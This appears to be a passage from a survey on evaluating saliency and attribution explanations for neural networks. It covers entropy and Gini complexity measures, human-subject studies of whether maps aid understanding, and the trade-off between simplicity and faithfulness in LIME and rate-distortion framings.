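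Optimising maps directly for a test makes the test's remaining gaps more important, because the optimiser may exploit them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) identifies a gap that no choice of baseline would close. Insertion and deletion measure only the network's output, but a partly restored picture of a bird might produce the answer "bird" through different internal steps from those used on the original photograph. The researchers optimised maps for the insertion curve and then examined the hidden layers as well as the output. If the internal steps differ, a map can have an excellent insertion score and still misdescribe how the network reached its answer for the original image.

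## Scoring simplicity with a formula

Scoring a map's complexity takes much less work than scoring its faithfulness, because the tester needs only the map and does not have to rerun the network or choose a replacement value. Nearly all the formulas measure how concentrated the map's scores are, on the assumption that people take in a few strong scores more easily than many weak ones. The formulas often disagree about which of two maps is simpler, and there is little evidence that any of them measures how well people understand a map.

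### Entropy and the effective number of features

A widely used score comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed it alongside faithfulness correlation. It starts by turning the map into shares. The absolute value of each feature's score $a_i$ is divided by the total for all $d$ features:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|}$$

The shares add up to 1, and the complexity of the map is their entropy:

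$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

$H$ ranges from 0, when one feature has all the weight, to $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal weight. Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change $H$, and evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it.

Entropy is easier to interpret as $\exp(H)$, the *effective number of features*, which is the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy. Suppose a map divides its weight among four patches in shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Its entropy is 1.21, so its effective number of features is 3.4. Four equal shares would give exactly 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 1.2.

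The conversion also shows how large an improvement is. Bhatt and colleagues report an entropy of 3.688 for a DeepLIFT map of a handwritten digit, equivalent to about 40 of the image's 784 pixels. By combining several explanations, they lowered it to 3.208, or about 25 pixels. The 13% drop in entropy therefore corresponds to a 38% drop in the effective number of pixels.

### Other measures of concentration

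Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to the absolute scores in an attribution map. With the shares sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(d)}$, the index is

$$G = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (2k - d - 1)\, p_{(k)}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all the shares are equal and $1 - 1/d$ when one feature has all the weight, so a *higher* index means a simpler map. The four-patch map scores 0.31.

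*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) sets out six properties that a sparsity measure should have and finds that the Gini index is the only common measure with all six. One is the "Robin Hood" property, which requires that moving weight from a large score to a small one lowers the sparsity (*Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, 2016). Entropy also has this property, since such a move raises the entropy. But it lacks two others, which concern copying every score and adding scores of zero, and both matter when maps differ in size.

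The simplest measure counts the features above some threshold. In the four-patch map, four patches have at least 10% of the weight but only two have at least 20%, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) instead counts how many features it takes to reach 80% of the total attribution. Its features are concepts, patterns that the network has learned to detect. For the four patches, this count would be three.

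Gomez and colleagues rescale a map so that its scores run from 0 to 1, then divide the highest score by the mean. This ratio distinguishes their four versions of one bird map, which had identical deletion and insertion scores. On their bird classifier, the ratio averaged 5.28 for Grad-CAM and 8.54 for a related method, Ablation-CAM. The mean score in a typical Grad-CAM map was therefore about 19% of the highest score, compared with 12% for Ablation-CAM.

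These measures can rank two maps in opposite orders. For example, one 100-pixel map might put half its weight on a single pixel and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 99, while another puts equal weight on each pixel in a patch of 40 and none on the rest.

| Measure | Dot with haze | Clean patch | Simpler map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of features | 19.9 | 40 | Dot |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.60 | Patch |
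| Pixels with at least 1% of the weight | 1 | 40 | Dot |
| Pixels needed for 80% of the weight | 61 | 32 | Patch |
| Highest score over mean, after rescaling | 100 | 2.5 | Dot |

Each haze pixel is about 1% as bright as the dot, so on a screen most people would see only the dot. Measured by entropy, the map still has about 20 features. Raw gradient maps tend to have a lot of faint background, so which method ranks as simplest can depend on the measure.

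### The same weights in different places

None of these measures depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling the scores among the pixels would leave every number in the table the same. Forty pixels with equal scores in an image of 784 have an entropy of 3.69 whether they form a 5-by-8 block on one stroke of the digit or are scattered over the whole image. A viewer would probably see the block as one thing and the scattered pixels as noise.

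*XRAI* (2019), which presents a method that attributes importance to regions, raises a similar problem with tests that allow each map the same number of pixels. A grainy map can spread those pixels over a large part of the image, which puts methods that produce connected regions at a disadvantage. The number of pixels is also a poor measure of how much they show. A few pixels along the edges of a cat can make it recognisable, while the same number in a patch of fur may not. The tests in *XRAI* therefore restore the chosen pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph and measure the entropy of the resulting picture instead of counting pixels.

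Some measures depend on position. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a spatial entropy, which takes pairs of pixels a given distance apart and measures how unpredictable their values are together. Calculating it for every distance and direction takes a lot of computation, so a simpler version treats all directions alike.

Spatial entropy measures how varied the brightness levels are, whereas the entropy of Bhatt and colleagues measures how evenly the weight is shared. The two can give opposite results. A uniformly grey map has the highest possible entropy of shares, $\ln d$, but its entropy of brightness levels is zero because it has only one level. A reader who sees "low entropy" in a paper needs to check which kind it is.

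*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) gives another position-sensitive measure, an estimate of how noisy a map is. The method passes a small filter, with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1), over the map and averages the squared responses. The filter gives zero wherever the map is flat and responds strongly to isolated pixels. For our forty pixels, each with a brightness of 1, the squared responses add up to 16 if the pixels form a block and 1,440 if they are scattered with at least two empty pixels between them.

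This noise score matches what a viewer would see much better than entropy does, but it too can favour an uninformative map. A uniformly grey map gets a perfect score because it has no noise. Myana and colleagues tested a setting of their method that pushed the weights towards uniformity. As they raised it, the noise score kept improving, while the scores for faithfulness and for locating the object peaked and then fell. They advise using the noise score only together with those measures.

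### Maps of different sizes

Because the maximum entropy is $\ln d$, a map with more pixels can get a higher score. Suppose we double the resolution in each direction by turning every pixel into four identical ones. Each new pixel has a quarter of the old share, so the new entropy is

$$H' = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} 4 \cdot \frac{p_i}{4} \ln \frac{p_i}{4} = H + \ln 4$$

The effective number of features has quadrupled, although the picture looks exactly the same.

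The effect is large for Grad-CAM because its grid is coarse. If we enlarge a 14-by-14 map with 20 effective cells to 224 by 224 by copying each cell, it has 5,120 effective pixels. If we score Grad-CAM on its own grid and a gradient map on the full image, Grad-CAM will seem simpler partly because its grid has fewer cells. Scoring both at full size creates the opposite bias, since one Grad-CAM cell covers 256 pixels and a gradient map could in principle highlight a single pixel.

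Dividing the effective number of features by $d$ solves the problem. In this example it gives 0.10 on both grids, because it measures the fraction of the image in use. Dividing the entropy by its maximum does not solve it, because the result still rises from 0.57 on the small grid to 0.79 on the large one.

The Gini index stays the same when every pixel is copied, but it rises when an empty margin is added. Surrounding the four-patch map with 96 blank patches raises its Gini index from 0.31 to 0.97 and leaves its entropy at 1.21. Entropy does change when pixels are copied, so resampling a medical scan alters the entropy of its map, while cropping out the empty background alters the Gini index.

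A similar effect may occur in *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), which explains image classifiers with a list of concepts and uses the Gini index to measure simplicity. The index rose steadily as the number of concepts increased from 5 to 50. The paper describes this as an improvement in sparsity, but a list of 50 concepts is hardly easier to read than a list of 5. Some of the rise could come from adding concepts with almost no weight, since the index cannot exceed 0.8 with 5 concepts but can reach 0.98 with 50.

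The number of features also matters for tabular data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, a version of SHAP and feature ablation (which replaces one feature at a time with its average) on 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features each. The models were logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble. Of the study's five measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity, entropy had the strongest correlation with the number of features, at 0.71.

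Some of that correlation is built into the formula. An explanation that gives every feature equal weight scores 1.39 with 4 features and 7.48 with 1,776, regardless of how the model works. Models trained on tables with more features may also use more of them, and a correlation with the raw entropy can't separate the two causes. Pereira and colleagues also found that entropy tended to be higher where the models predicted better, and they suggest that the number of features may explain this as well.

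The choice of method also made a large difference. For the examples that every model got wrong on the datasets with the best-performing models, the average entropy was 4.97 for LIME (about 144 effective features), 5.22 for SHAP (about 185) and 2.57 for feature ablation (about 13). The settings probably contributed to the gap, because Pereira and colleagues fitted LIME's linear model with ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any exactly zero, whereas the original LIME outputs only a few features. The highest entropy in the study was 7.19, for SHAP, or about 1,300 effective features, which is too many for a person to read.

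### Maps that are simple because they are wrong

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a single-pixel map gets the best possible entropy, and suggest that optimising complexity may suit tabular data better than images. A program that marked the top left pixel of every image, without running the network, would get a perfect score. Fake-CAM did the opposite, highlighting almost everything, and scored best on average drop.

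Ordinary methods can benefit from the same weakness. *GANMEX* (2020) studies maps that explain why a network chose one class over a particular alternative. It uses the Gini index, which is reasonable because such maps should mark only the differences between the two classes. Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline. With a baseline of zero, it scored about as well as the best methods, but the researchers suspected that this was partly because it wrongly hid some key features.

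The opposite mistake occurs when the evidence really is spread out. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial image labelled "forest". An occlusion map marked all the forest pixels evenly, which is sensible and easy to describe in words. But its Gini index was only 0.08, lower than that of a compact but misleading map.

Subhash and colleagues describe a measure, called effective complexity, that rules out the single-pixel map by counting only as many features as the network needs. It keeps the top-ranked features fixed, lets the others vary, and finds the smallest number of fixed features that holds the expected error below a chosen limit. A map that marks one irrelevant pixel would score badly because the network's output would change when the other pixels varied. But this measure requires running the network on altered inputs,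 so the tester again has to decide how to alter them, and the result mixes simplicity with faithfulness.

### The case for treating low entropy as comprehensible

Bhatt and colleagues give two reasons for wanting low complexity. One is that people cannot process much information at once. This is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't show that the entropy of pixel scores measures how much a person has to process. They also cite an argument from the philosophy of science for "minimal model explanations", which contain only relevant and representative features. But if a network uses half the picture, half the picture is relevant, and a minimal explanation of its answer will have high entropy.

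Subhash and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the effort of working through an explanation affected how useful it was. One study they cite used sets of if-then rules and described their complexity by the number of lines, terms per line, repeated terms and distinct ideas a reader had to handle. Those results may not carry over to heatmaps, because people read rules one by one but see a heatmap all at once. Subhash and colleagues also say that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

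Other researchers assume the connection. Bhusal and colleagues write that sparse explanations are easier to comprehend, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) calls them more "human-friendly". Gomez and colleagues are more careful, saying that one could argue a narrowly focused map is easier to understand, but that this still needs testing with users.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph, and described the maps by the entropy of their brightness levels. People were more likely to accept maps that were nearly black and white, which gives some support to the idea that clear contrast helps. But they also accepted maps that spilled over the object's edges more readily than maps that covered too little of it, so a smaller highlighted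 area was not always better. The task measured how plausible people found the maps, not how well they understood the network.

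## Testing whether people understand an explanation

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether a map matches an object, which people can do without learning anything about the network. To test whether an explanation helps people understand a network, researchers need tasks in which the right answer depends on what the network does. Studies using such tasks have found that computed scores are mostly poor predictors of how much an explanation helps.

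### The main kinds of test

The most direct test is *forward simulation*, in which participants study some images with the network's answers and explanations, then predict its answers for new images. A prediction is correct if it matches the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, therefore counts matches with the network separately from correct identifications of the bird. Someone who recognises the birds and ignores the explanations will still do well if the network is nearly always right, so a good test includes many images the network gets wrong.

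The explanation can also give away the answer. If participants see explanations while they guess the network's output, a map that is all red for one class and all blue for the other would produce perfect scores without teaching anyone how the network works. Some researchers therefore hide the explanations during the test.

Other tests have people look for a bias or an error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, and asked people before and after showing them explanations whether they trusted it. In later studies, people decided whether a single prediction was correct. Users of real systems often have to make that decision, but people may catch a mistake just by looking at the photograph.

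Researchers can also ask people to choose the better of two networks. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) note in *HIVE* that early studies of visual explanations typically asked which explanation seemed more reasonable or which network seemed more trustworthy. The second question has a right answer if the researchers know which network is more accurate, but people may just prefer the network with tidier explanation maps.

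An experiment in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) shows how misleading that preference can be. In it, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from networks trained in different ways, without being told which was which. Their average trust, on a five-point scale, was 2.02 for ordinary networks, whose maps were noisy, and 3.14 for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image, with a smoothing step added. Yet the ordinary networks classified about 90% of normal test images correctly, and the more trusted ones about 80%.

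Ratings of clarity or satisfaction are the easiest results to collect, and they are the right measure of whether people will accept an explanation, but they are a poor measure of understanding. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

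Some studies combine a task with ratings. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants first said which of two objects a heatmap pointed to, then learned the answer and rated how well the map conveyed it. The choices are stronger evidence of understanding than the ratings, because a map can seem clearer once people know what it is supposed to show.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online for three forward-simulation experiments. They excluded people who failed checks of attention and understanding, which left about 240 in each experiment, divided into eight groups of about 30.

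Six of the groups each saw maps from a different attribution method. A seventh saw only the images and the network's answers. The eighth saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of an image without using the network. This control group tested whether *any* coloured overlay would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

In each of three sessions, participants studied a different set of five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw no maps during the test but could look back at the five examples. A method's *Utility* is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, combined over the three sessions, so a value above 1 means that the maps helped.

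The experiments represented three uses of explanations:

- **Finding a bias.** The network told huskies from wolves by the background. It was wrong about half of the images shown, so people who simply named the animal would score 50%.
- **Learning a strategy.** The network sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. It seemed to rely on fine details such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
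- **Understanding failures.** An ImageNet network told red foxes from kit foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
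| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no maps. The largest improvement was with Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, where average accuracy rose from about 62% to 82%. No method helped on the foxes. The control maps had little effect on accuracy for the leaves, and accuracy was slightly lower with them in the other two experiments, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

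The best method depended on the task. The plain gradient was among the least helpful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most helpful for leaves, while Grad-CAM fell from first to the middle of the ranking. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the background in the husky and wolf images is a large feature, while leaf veins are small. Gradient maps break a large area into specks, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs a vein. If they are right, no method can be the most comprehensible for every network, because the size of the features that matter varies.

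An earlier forward-simulation study had also found only a small benefit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave people maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps helped participants notice some of the features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

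### Did faithfulness or complexity predict the benefit?

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's Utility with its deletion score to test whether more faithful maps teach people more. They found no sign that methods with better scores helped more. In the two experiments where maps helped, the least useful methods included some with the best deletion scores, and any overall relation was weak and possibly negative. Insertion and faithfulness correlation predicted Utility no better. Low faithfulness also did not explain why maps failed to help in the fox experiment, because the scores there were similar to those in the other experiments.

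They measured the maps' complexity with JPEG compression, because a simple picture compresses into a smaller file. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on where the pixels are. On huskies and wolves, complexity was strongly related to usefulness, and the method with the simplest maps was the most useful. On leaves, the result was inconclusive. Complexity could not explain why maps helped with two tasks and not the third.

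Each experiment compared only six methods, with about 30 people per method, so each correlation is based on six points. That is enough to show that the scores are not reliable predictors, but the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relation. The methods also differed in many ways. A method with a better deletion score might also produce noisier maps, and the noise could cancel the benefit.

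Colin and colleagues propose another reason for the failure on foxes. An attribution map shows *where* the network found its evidence but not *what* it found there. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the map doesn't show whether the network responds to their width, colour or shape. To test this, they cut out patches at the highest-scoring places and computed how visually similar the patches from the two classes were. In general, the more alike the patches were, the less the maps helped. Similarity was between 0.38 and 0.41 for every method on foxes, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 on huskies and wolves.

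The distinction between "where" and "what" fits the leaf results less well. The patches for Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any on foxes, yet those maps significantly improved people's predictions. The distinction is still a plausible account of the fox result, but these numbers do not establish a level of similarity above which maps stop improving predictions.

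### Deciding whether the network is right

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the class names and used photographs of bird species, so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. With Grad-CAM maps, people accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so the explanations apparently made even most incorrect predictions seem reasonable.

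In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and were asked to choose the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on the bird photographs, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. They were better at identifying the class the network had *predicted*, doing so 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave people some information about which class the network had chosen, but did not help them judge whether that choice was correct.

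BagNet's heatmaps are an especially clear example of explanations that are faithful but hard to understand. The network makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each and answers with the class that has the highest total. Because the heatmaps are part of this computation, no deletion test is needed to establish that they are faithful. People could identify the network's answer by picking the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps. On bird photographs, they identified it 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps looked too much alike.

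Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of network that compare parts of an image with stored patches from the training pictures. They simplified these networks' explanations after participants in pilot studies found one of them overwhelming. Colin and colleagues object that this makes the comparison unfair, since complexity is one reason an explanation is hard to use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the questions did not match how such networks reach their answers. These objections affect the ranking of the four methods more than the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

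Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they learned how they had done. They still valued having explanations. On average, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with them before they would use it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 lay people accept or reject a network's answers. Everyone saw the image, the predicted label and the network's confidence. One group saw only these, and each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation. The test used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and images altered to fool the network.

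| Shown with the confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet (%) | Correct decisions, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for a limited set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. The map of the eye-catching object comes from a separate program that uses no information from the classifier, yet on ImageNet the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. Better decisions therefore do not prove that people understood the network, because a map that only directs their attention to the object may help just as much.

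On ImageNet, people did best when shown three similar training images, which show what the predicted class looks like, as a heatmap cannot. On dog breeds, which most participants knew little about, people made significantly worse decisions with either these examples or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, reports that other kinds of explanation usually did better than the maps.

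Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three scores based on how well a map overlaps a box drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 elsewhere. Kim and colleagues similarly found almost no relation between such scores and people's confidence in a prediction. Because these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, the results add to those of Colin and colleagues by showing that plausible maps did not reliably help people either.

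### Changing only the correctness of the explanation

In all of these studies, maps that differed in faithfulness also differed in appearance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by inventing both the data and the classifier. They drew wavy curves and hid a small peak or valley in each. The simulated AI labeled a curve "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley, and a heatmap marked the place to look. The random waves were about the same size as the hidden feature, so people could hardly find it without the heatmap.

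The researchers divided the 200 participants into four groups. For one group, the heatmap covered the feature exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature, without changing how it looked. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more with the heatmap visible but no feedback.

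Average accuracy was 69.0% with exact heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, against 50% for guessing. The difference between the top two groups was statistically inconclusive, but the two lowest groups did clearly worse than the group with exact heatmaps. So correctness matters when it varies a lot and everything else stays the same. Baer and colleagues suggest that small differences in correctness may not affect people, and that below some level more errors don't lower accuracy further because people have already stopped learning.

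This may be why deletion scores failed to predict Utility, since the real methods in such comparisons often have similar scores. However, nobody knows which deletion score would correspond to the 85% overlap in this experiment. The curves were also deliberately unfamiliar, whereas people can often work out a good deal from photographs on their own.

Of the 51 people shown exact heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. Self-ratings were a poor measure of understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though the group did barely better than chance. In the group with exact heatmaps, 59% agreed.

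### Sparsity and people's ratings

Recent studies that include sparsity scores have mostly compared them with ratings. In the experiment with graduate students, the noisiest maps had the lowest Gini index and the worst ratings, but the index did not reflect the students' preference between the two less noisy kinds. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the index was 0.49 for ordinary networks, 0.68 for attack-resistant ones and 0.67 for attack-resistant ones with smoothing. Although the last two scores were nearly equal, 58% of the students chose the smoothed maps as the most comprehensible and 27% chose the unsmoothed ones, which some described as "sharper but incomplete".

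Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the input that would change the model's answer. They had 167 people rate 85 of these explanations for models that use tables of data. Across the explanations, the number of changed features had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the overall rating. It was related to some of the ratings for a mushroom dataset but not for a heart disease dataset. Combinations of up to seven computed scores did not reliably predict the ratings.

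Neither study tested whether sparser explanations help people predict a model. Some evidence suggests that counting features is the wrong approach. *XALIGN* (2026) cites experiments by Lage and colleagues in which the mental effort demanded by an explanation predicted people's performance better than model size did.

### How far computed scores can replace people

The best argument for computed scores is that researchers need to make far more comparisons than they can test with people. Individual studies can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method on one task, and Kim and colleagues spent $70 on a Grad-CAM study. But designing a good experiment takes time and skill, and a researcher adjusting a method's settings may want to compare hundreds of versions. Subhash and colleagues recommend using computed properties to find promising methods before running more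 expensive studies with people. The right properties depend on the task. A loan applicant needs a short list on which every suggested change works, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may accept some false leads to miss fewer real ones.

Experiments with people also cannot replace faithfulness scores. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, so researchers who chose explanations only by how much they helped people might choose a false one. The failure of deletion to predict human performance is evidence against treating a better deletion score as a sign that people will understand more, but it is not evidence that deletion fails to measure faithfulness.

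The case for using complexity scores in place of people is weaker, because the scores are supposed to represent comprehensibility itself. The main support from natural images is one strong correlation, on huskies and wolves, with complexity measured by JPEG compression instead of entropy or the Gini index. It is reasonable to use these scores to reject maps that are mostly noise, but not to conclude from them that the sparser of two fairly clean maps is easier to understand.

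Researchers could rely more on a computed score if they first checked it against people's performance. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) does this for a score of single units in a network, using experiments in which people try to pick the image that goes with a unit. Researchers could do the same for attribution maps by measuring how well people predict a network's behavior from maps of varying entropy but equal faithfulness. They would probably have to repeat the check for each kind of task, since different maps were most helpful for huskies and for leaves.

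## Why a simpler explanation usually loses accuracy

Simplifying a map usually makes it less faithful, so it would be hard to find maps that differ in entropy but are equally faithful. LIME's formula shows why, with one term for accuracy and another for simplicity.

### The two terms in LIME's formula

For an input $x$, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

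Here $f$ is the network's score for one class, and $G$ is a family of possible surrogates $g$. LIME normally uses linear models with one on-off input for each patch of an image or word of a text.

$\mathcal{L}$ is the local error. It compares the network's score with the surrogate's on each copy $z$ of the input that has some patches or words switched off:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

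The vector $z'$ lists which switches are on in the copy $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, so errors on heavily altered copies count for less. The user sets $\sigma$, which controls how quickly the weight shrinks.

$\Omega$ is the penalty for complexity. For a linear model it can count the weights that differ from zero, and for a decision tree it can measure how deep the tree goes. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to $K$ features and to infinity for more than $K$. The user chooses $K$, and LIME therefore looks for the most accurate surrogate within that limit rather than weighing simplicity against accuracy. Searching every set of $K$ features would take too long, so LIME picks the features with an approximate method and then fits their weights.

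Any list of five weighted features can be extended to ten by adding five with a weight of zero, which leaves its error unchanged. The best list of ten therefore can't have a larger error than the best list of five, and it will usually have a smaller one. This basic argument for a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy holds for any measure of error, but it applies only to the best list of each length. A long list from a poor method can easily be less accurate than a short list from a good one.

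### A worked example

Suppose a network computes $f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d$, every input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The output is 10, and the inputs contribute exactly 4, 3, 2 and 1. We can simplify this explanation by keeping the largest contributions and setting the others to zero.

| Scores kept | Map | Faithfulness correlation | Mean squared error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.28 |
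| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 3.50 | 0 |

The correlation uses every subset of a given size, and in this example the size doesn't affect the result. The squared error compares each input's score with the drop in output when only that input is set to zero, averaged over the four inputs. As the map gets simpler, both measures of faithfulness get worse, slowly at first and then quickly. Leaving out $d$ lowers the correlation by less than 0.02, but leaving out $b$, $c$ and $d$ lowers it by more than 0.2.

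Now suppose the network computes $f = 9a + b$ and ignores $c$ and $d$. The output is again 10, but the exact map is 9, 1, 0, 0. If we keep only the first score, the correlation is still 0.99 and the squared error is 0.25, one fourteenth of the error of the one-score map in the table. How much accuracy a simpler explanation loses therefore depends on how much of the output comes from a few inputs. A short explanation can be accurate for a classifier that recognises horses by a tag in the corner, but a short explanation made of pixels can't be accurate for a network that uses evidence from every part of a forest.

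This is a reason not to use the same $K$ for every input. With $K = 1$, both functions get a one-feature explanation, but one explanation is much less accurate. Suppose we instead add a penalty of 0.5 per feature to the squared error. The explanation with the lowest total then has three features for the first function and one for the second. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could vary between inputs, but they used a constant in their experiments.

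### Features that work only together

Some functions defeat a list of separate scores even when the list leaves nothing out. Take $f = a \times b$, again with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1. It drops by 1 if we remove $a$, by 1 if we remove $b$, and by 1 if we remove both. Scores $s_a$ and $s_b$ that predicted all three drops would have to satisfy

$$s_a = 1, \qquad s_b = 1, \qquad s_a + s_b = 1$$

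which is impossible. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1 and so predicts a drop of 2 when both are removed. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input 0.5, which is right for removing both and wrong for removing either one. The scores with the smallest total squared error are 2/3 each, and they are wrong by 1/3 in all three cases.

The list already has a score for each input, but separate scores can't express "both inputs are needed". That short sentence describes the function completely when inputs are either on or off. Adding a third number for the pair would also solve the problem here, but a function of ten on-off inputs can require as many as 1,023 numbers, one for each combination of inputs that could be removed.

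Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of patches can explain this label, because the evidence is the colour of the whole picture.

### Explanations as lossy compression

Saving a photograph as a smaller file usually loses some detail, and engineers describe this with a curve that shows the least possible distortion at each file size. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply the idea to explanations. An explanation is a set $S$ of input features. Its size corresponds to the file size, and its distortion is the expected change in the network's output when the features outside $S$ take random values:

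$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(y)\big)^2\right], \qquad R(\epsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The random input $y$ matches $x$ on $S$. $R(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of features that keeps the distortion at or below $\epsilon$.

In the example with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose we set each input outside $S$ to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The distortion is 0.25 with the three largest features in $S$, 1.75 with two and 6.25 with one. For $9a + b$, the distortion is 0.25 with only $a$ in $S$. A user who accepts a distortion of 0.25 therefore needs three features for the first function and one for the second. $R(\epsilon)$ never rises as $\epsilon$ increases, so some trade-off is built into the definition, but the steepness of the curve varies from network to network.

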